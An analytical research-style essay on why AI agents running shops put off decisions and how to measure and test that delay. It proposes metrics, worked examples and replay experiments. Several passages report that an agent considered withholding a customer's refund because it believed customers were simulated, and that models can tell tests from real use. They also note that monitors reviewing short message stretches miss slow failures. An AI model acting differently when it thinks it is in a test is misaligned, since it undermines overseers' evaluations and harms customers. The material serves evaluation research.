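### What each explanation predicts

These causes can operate together. Luna lost its handbook, nothing in its routine prompted it to review the worker's record, and its training may have made it too lenient. Even so, the effect of each remedy should depend on which cause matters most.

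The best-tested change is swapping the model while keeping the harness. In *CEO-Bench*, models behaved very differently in the same harness. Fable 5's activity also depended on the harness, so neither the loop nor the model can be the only cause of passivity. Andon Labs' replays of the dismissal also compared models, but only after staff had raised the subject.

In the table, "perfect notes" means an accurate record that is always in the agent's context. The last row lists what has been tried in Vending-Bench, CEO-Bench and Project Vend.

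| Main cause | Perfect notes | Weekly list of open decisions | Stated cost of delay | Different model, same harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost memory | Most delays end | Delays shrink because the list restores lost plans | Little change, unless it reminds the agent of a lost plan | Models that fill the window slowly or keep better notes delay less |
| No agenda | Little change | Most delays end | Faster decisions on matters the agent has noticed | All models delay |
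| Training to please or be careful | Little change | The agent makes routine decisions but still avoids disappointing people | Helps most when no one will be upset | Large differences between developers |
| Missing business training | Little change | Prompt decisions, but often poor ones | Helps if the agent had misjudged the cost | Models with the training do better |
| Preference for inaction | Little change | Many decisions end in "no change" | The agent acts only when the cost is very high | Models differ in how much they favour the default |
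| Tried so far? | In part. Claudius received better records along with other changes | No. CEO-Bench requires only a weekly cash forecast | No | Yes, in Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench |

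## How delay and avoidance could be measured

An agent's final balance doesn't show how long it put off a decision, so anyone testing whether better notes or a weekly list of open decisions would make it decide sooner has to measure the delay itself. Suppose two agents start with $2,000 each and run identical shops for 100 days. A shop earns $30 a day with its old wholesaler and $50 a day with a cheaper one. The first agent has all the information it needs on day 0 but doesn't switch until day 40, so it earns 40 × $30 + 60 × $50 = $4,200. The second switches at once and earns $5,000, but spends $800 of it on mugs that nobody buys. Both finish with $6,200, though a deadline for choosing a wholesaler would have helped only the first agent.

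Something similar happened when Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had 15 models each run a simulated export shop ten times, starting with $80,000. Qwen 3.7 Max finished with $47,956 on average and MiniMax M3 with $43,064, a small gap given how much their runs varied. Both paid over $20,000 in fines for breaking trading rules. But Qwen invested only 22 percent of its starting capital, while MiniMax invested 61 percent and sold less than a third of its stock.

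How much capital an agent uses is a better clue than its balance, but it doesn't measure delay either. An agent that invests a little on the first day and never considers investing more can get the same figure as one that weighs a purchase for weeks. Qwen's fines came to more than three quarters of the $32,000 it lost. Its idle money probably cost it mainly profit it never made, which an account balance doesn't record. Pan and colleagues estimated what was possible by writing fixed programs that used only information available to the agents. The best program finished with $436,195.

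### Four measures from a log

Here is an invented log of a shop that needs a new coffee supplier:

| Day | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The current supplier raises its price. The agent asks suppliers B and C for quotes |
| 4 | B offers a six-month contract that would save $18 a day. C promises a quote on day 9 |
| 9 | C's quote would save $12 a day |
| 12 | The agent writes that it will choose a supplier tomorrow |
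| 20 | The agent writes the same note again |
| 30 | The agent signs with B |

**Decision lag** is the number of days between when the agent had the information it needed and when it committed to a decision. If it had the information on day 9 and committed on day 30, the lag is 21 days.

**Money forgone** compares what the agent did with the best action available to it at the time. On day 9 the best action was to sign with B, so the delay cost 21 × $18 = $378.

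Waiting for C cost $90. If C had beaten B by $6 a day, the shop would have gained $1,080 over the six months, so the wait was worthwhile if the chance of this was above about 8 percent. Someone who thinks B's offer was already good enough on day 4 would instead count a lag of 26 days and a cost of $468.

This measure doesn't use hindsight, so the $378 figure stays the same even if B goes out of business in the second month. *Late but Valuable* (2026) applies the same principle to decisions that take seconds, scoring each one by its expected value given the evidence available at the time. If a model answers too late, a default action replaces its answer. The shop's default is to keep paying the old supplier.

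*Scores Are Not Decisions*, a 2026 paper on when agents should stop adding tools to a task, proves a useful result about adding up such losses. The total loss is

Σ |Δ*ₜ*| × (1 if the choice at step *t* was wrong, 0 if it was right)

where Δ*ₜ* is the difference between stopping at step *t* and the best result the agent could get by continuing. For the shop, stopping means signing a contract, and the payoffs have to be expected ones. The days of waiting for C's quote add nothing, and each of the 21 days after it adds $18.

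The **self-started share** is the proportion of large decisions that the agent raised unprompted. Suppose a shop faced ten large decisions in six months. The agent raised three, staff raised five, and nobody raised the other two. The share is 30 percent, but a reviewer who counted only the decisions in the log would get 3 out of 8, or 37.5 percent. To find the missing two, reviewers would have to ask the same questions about suppliers, prices, hours and staff for each month.

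The **escalated share** should cover only decisions the agent had the authority to make. If an agent faced eight decisions, two of which needed the owner's approval, and it escalated two of the other six, its escalated share is a third.

Neither share should be a target. An agent can raise its self-started share by proposing a new lease every week, and an agent that never escalates will sometimes dismiss people it shouldn't.

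### Who decides that the agent knew enough

In a real shop, people have to judge when waiting stopped being worthwhile. At least two experienced shop managers could read the log one day at a time, without seeing later entries or the final result, and mark the first day they would have committed or refused. They should work separately, and none of them should have set up the agent.

Some of the logs reviewers read should come from agents that decided promptly, because reviewers who expect a mistake tend to find one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to mark the first mistake in coding agents' work in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Two of the four main judges marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

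Simple percentages can make the managers' agreement look better than it is. Suppose two managers each say that the agent delayed too long in 10 of 50 decisions, and they give the same verdict in 42. That is 84 percent agreement, but they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.2² + 0.8²) if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

*κ* = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

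This is only moderate agreement. For the dates, it is more useful to report how many days apart the managers were and how much that changes the money forgone. In the coffee example, a five-day disagreement changes it by $90.

I'd expect plenty of disagreement.

In the coding study, the two most similar judges from different model generations marked the same step in only 21 of 57 runs. A human and an AI annotator working from the same pages agreed in 15 of 30.

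Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, either. Two closely related OpenAI models agreed in 52 of 57 runs, probably because they are alike. Shen and colleagues checked the judges by restarting the agent just before and just after the steps the judges had marked, at least 16 times each. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. Delay may be even harder to locate than a coding mistake because the loss builds up slowly; in the coffee log, no single day accounts for even 5 percent of it.

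Reviewers could get another date by restarting a copy of the agent from each day of the log and asking it whether more information would help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) uses a similar method and finds that agents rarely stop searching when they judge further evidence useless. If the copy answers on day 9 that it needs nothing more, the original agent is very unlikely to have been waiting for information on day 20. But an agent can be sure too early. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures how firmly an agent has settled on a course, and warns that confidently wrong behaviour can look just as stable as correct behaviour. The managers' date should therefore remain the main one.

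### Benchmarks that score timing

Several 2026 studies score the timing of decisions, but mostly over seconds or within a single task. *Late but Valuable* compares quick and slow answers under a deadline. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) inserts a clarification at different points in a long task to measure how its value changes with timing. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) points out that most benchmarks pause the environment while the agent decides, which can favour a slow, careful agent over a fast one that would do better in practice.

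The business benchmarks mainly rank agents by money. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models by the funds they had left after a simulated year of running a start-up. *Business Arena* comes closer to measuring delay, because it traces each gain and loss to the action that caused it. But a purchase the agent never made leaves no transaction to trace. None of these business benchmarks appears to report how long an agent took to commit once it had enough information.

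Scoring decisions one at a time could also miss the problem. In *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game, an agent conserved its resources and made choices that looked sensible each turn, but it failed to acquire productive assets early and entered the late game in a weak position.

### What a single shop can't show

A real shop provides only one run to study, and results can vary widely between runs even in the same simulated market. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten *Business Arena* runs averaged $188,488 with a standard deviation of $66,641, and one finished below its starting capital. Anyone who saw only that run would badly misjudge the model. Andon Market is even harder to interpret because, according to a chart that Petersson showed in his talk, three Claude models ran it between early March and 22 June, so a delay could have begun under one model and ended under another.

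Publicity makes it hard to estimate how much money an agent missed out on. An extra tray of buns might have sold out while newspapers were writing about the Stockholm café, but the same tray might have gone stale if it had been ordered a month later. Curious customers also test the agents. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs said people usually tried to trick each of its office vending agents several times a day, and acknowledged that this might make the deployments less realistic.

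In the same report, the company's staff regularly intervened. They handled refunds by hand, so they caused some of the delays. They also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could refocus it, and they scheduled a daily message asking the agents to reflect on their goals and actions. An agent that makes a hard choice after such a message might not have made it otherwise, so a log has to record every human prompt, including routine ones.

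The models that Andon Labs used to monitor its agents received only short, overlapping stretches of messages. This works reasonably well for catching an offensive email but poorly for catching a supplier decision that has been open for months, because no single stretch looks wrong. The company also periodically reviewed longer stretches, which would be more useful for detecting delayed decisions.

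Few human results are available for comparison. One person played the original Vending-Bench, and no human manager has run Andon Market with the same budget, staff and customers. As an easier substitute, researchers could give experienced managers the agent's log and ask them to decide at each point, though the managers would know that their own money and reputation weren't at stake.

Simulations avoid most of these problems, but the agent may realise it is in one. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a defective item and wrote, "I could reasonably skip [paying] it since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons this way might also fire a simulated worker more readily than a real one, so a simulation could make a hesitant agent look decisive. It could also make a decisive agent look hesitant, if the agent makes less effort because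 the shop isn't real.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Because the models were asked, these scores don't measure how often they would consider the question unprompted while running a shop.

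### Copying a business and running it again

Andon Labs starts with a real business and continues it in simulation. It preserves the agent's history up to a chosen moment and clones the agent's working environment. The agent then deals with simulated events, which Andon Labs can repeat as often as it likes or run with a different model in charge.

Petersson said that this dramatically reduces the agent's awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. On stage, he asked an agent running a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running "a very real store". One answer is weak evidence, since a model could suspect a simulation without saying so, and he gave no figures for the reduction. The first few turns also matter least in a test of delay, which has to run for simulated weeks.

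Changing the model creates another difficulty. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Gemini looked more like tests than those written by Claude, whichever model was judging, and that rewriting up to the last nine messages didn't remove the difference. If GPT-5.5 takes over a history that Gemini wrote, its behaviour may partly reflect that history.

The published use of the method replayed the request for the song associated with Nazi marches. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song in about half of 25 trials, sometimes after noting its history in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

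Zero out of 25 sounds conclusive, but it leaves room for a fairly high rate. If a model plays the song with probability *p*, the chance that it refuses 25 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. The bound would fall below 5 percent after 59 refusals in a row, and below 1 percent after 299. The dismissal replays are much less informative because each model had only three runs. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended dismissal, but by the same calculation its true rate could be as high as 63 percent.

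### A test for a large decision

The same method could test whether an agent puts off a large decision. Suppose Andon Labs simulates its San Francisco shop as it stood on 22 June, with $66,612 in the bank. The organiser of a 120-day street market offers the shop a stall for a non-refundable $7,000, just over a tenth of its cash. Half of such stalls earn $100 a day after wages and stock, and the rest earn $40. The organiser will run a short trial and send the result on day 5.

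Paying for the stall at once has an expected profit of $1,400. Waiting for the trial and paying only if the result is good has an expected profit of 0.5 × (115 × $100 − $7,000) = $2,250, so the agent should wait. Once a good result arrives, the stall is worth $4,500 in profit, and each further day of delay costs $100.

The testers should choose a moment when the agent faces no urgent crisis and has had no recent hint from staff. Its instructions should already allow it to spend $10,000 without approval. The testers shouldn't give it a list of options, since a list would remind it to choose. They should leave it with its normal tools and record whether it pays, refuses, asks for more information, escalates or does nothing. If it escalates, a simulated owner should reply the same day that the decision is the agent's.

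*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends changing one declared factor in each copy. Five copies would separate the main explanations:

| Copy | What changes | Sound response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | Good result on day 5 | Pay on day 5 |
| Bad result | The trial shows $40 a day | Refuse on day 5 |
| Late result | The good result arrives on day 15 | Wait, then pay on day 15 |
| Refundable | On day 5 the organiser also agrees to refund unused days | Pay on day 5 |
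| Direct question | Staff ask for a decision on day 5 | Pay on day 5 |

An agent that pays in the bad-result copy is agreeing too readily, and one that pays before day 15 in the late-result copy isn't weighing the value of waiting. If it is slow in the main copy but quick in the refundable one, it is probably delaying because the decision is hard to reverse. If it acts only when asked the direct question, it may have forgotten the offer or never treated it as a decision. Another copy that keeps the offer always in view could distinguish these two explanations.

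The testers should also make the payment themselves in some copies and let the agent carry on. If an agent waits every time, replaying its choice can't show what paying would have brought. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) solves this problem by substituting a different action. These copies need to run for long enough. When Pan and colleagues repeatedly copied a simulated shop and kept the most promising versions, the shop ended with $108,878 if they chose every five days but only $93,111 if they chose every day. Versions that looked best after one day often weren't the best in the long run.

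About 40 runs of each copy would be a sensible start. If an agent pays within a week of the good result in 80 percent of refundable runs and 50 percent of main runs, 40 runs of each would detect the difference about four times in five, and 25 runs of each would detect it about three times in five.

If 30 percent of the variation in an agent's choices comes from the situation, 40 runs from one moment provide about as much information about its general habits as three independent runs. Five runs from each of eight moments would provide as much as about 18 independent runs. The testers should therefore use several dates and, ideally, several businesses.

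Cost is a serious obstacle. Andon Market spent $15,744 on tokens between 4 March and 22 June, or about $143 a day. At that rate, 200 runs of 20 days each would cost over $570,000 for a single model. A copy without real customers might cost much less, and testers could save more by ending each run as soon as the agent pays or refuses. In a purely simulated company, the same 200 runs would cost under $3,000 at the daily rate of Opus 4.8's best run in *CEO-Bench*, which cost $348 for 500 days. Testers could first try all five copies in such a simulation, then pay for realistic versions of only those that produce a difference.
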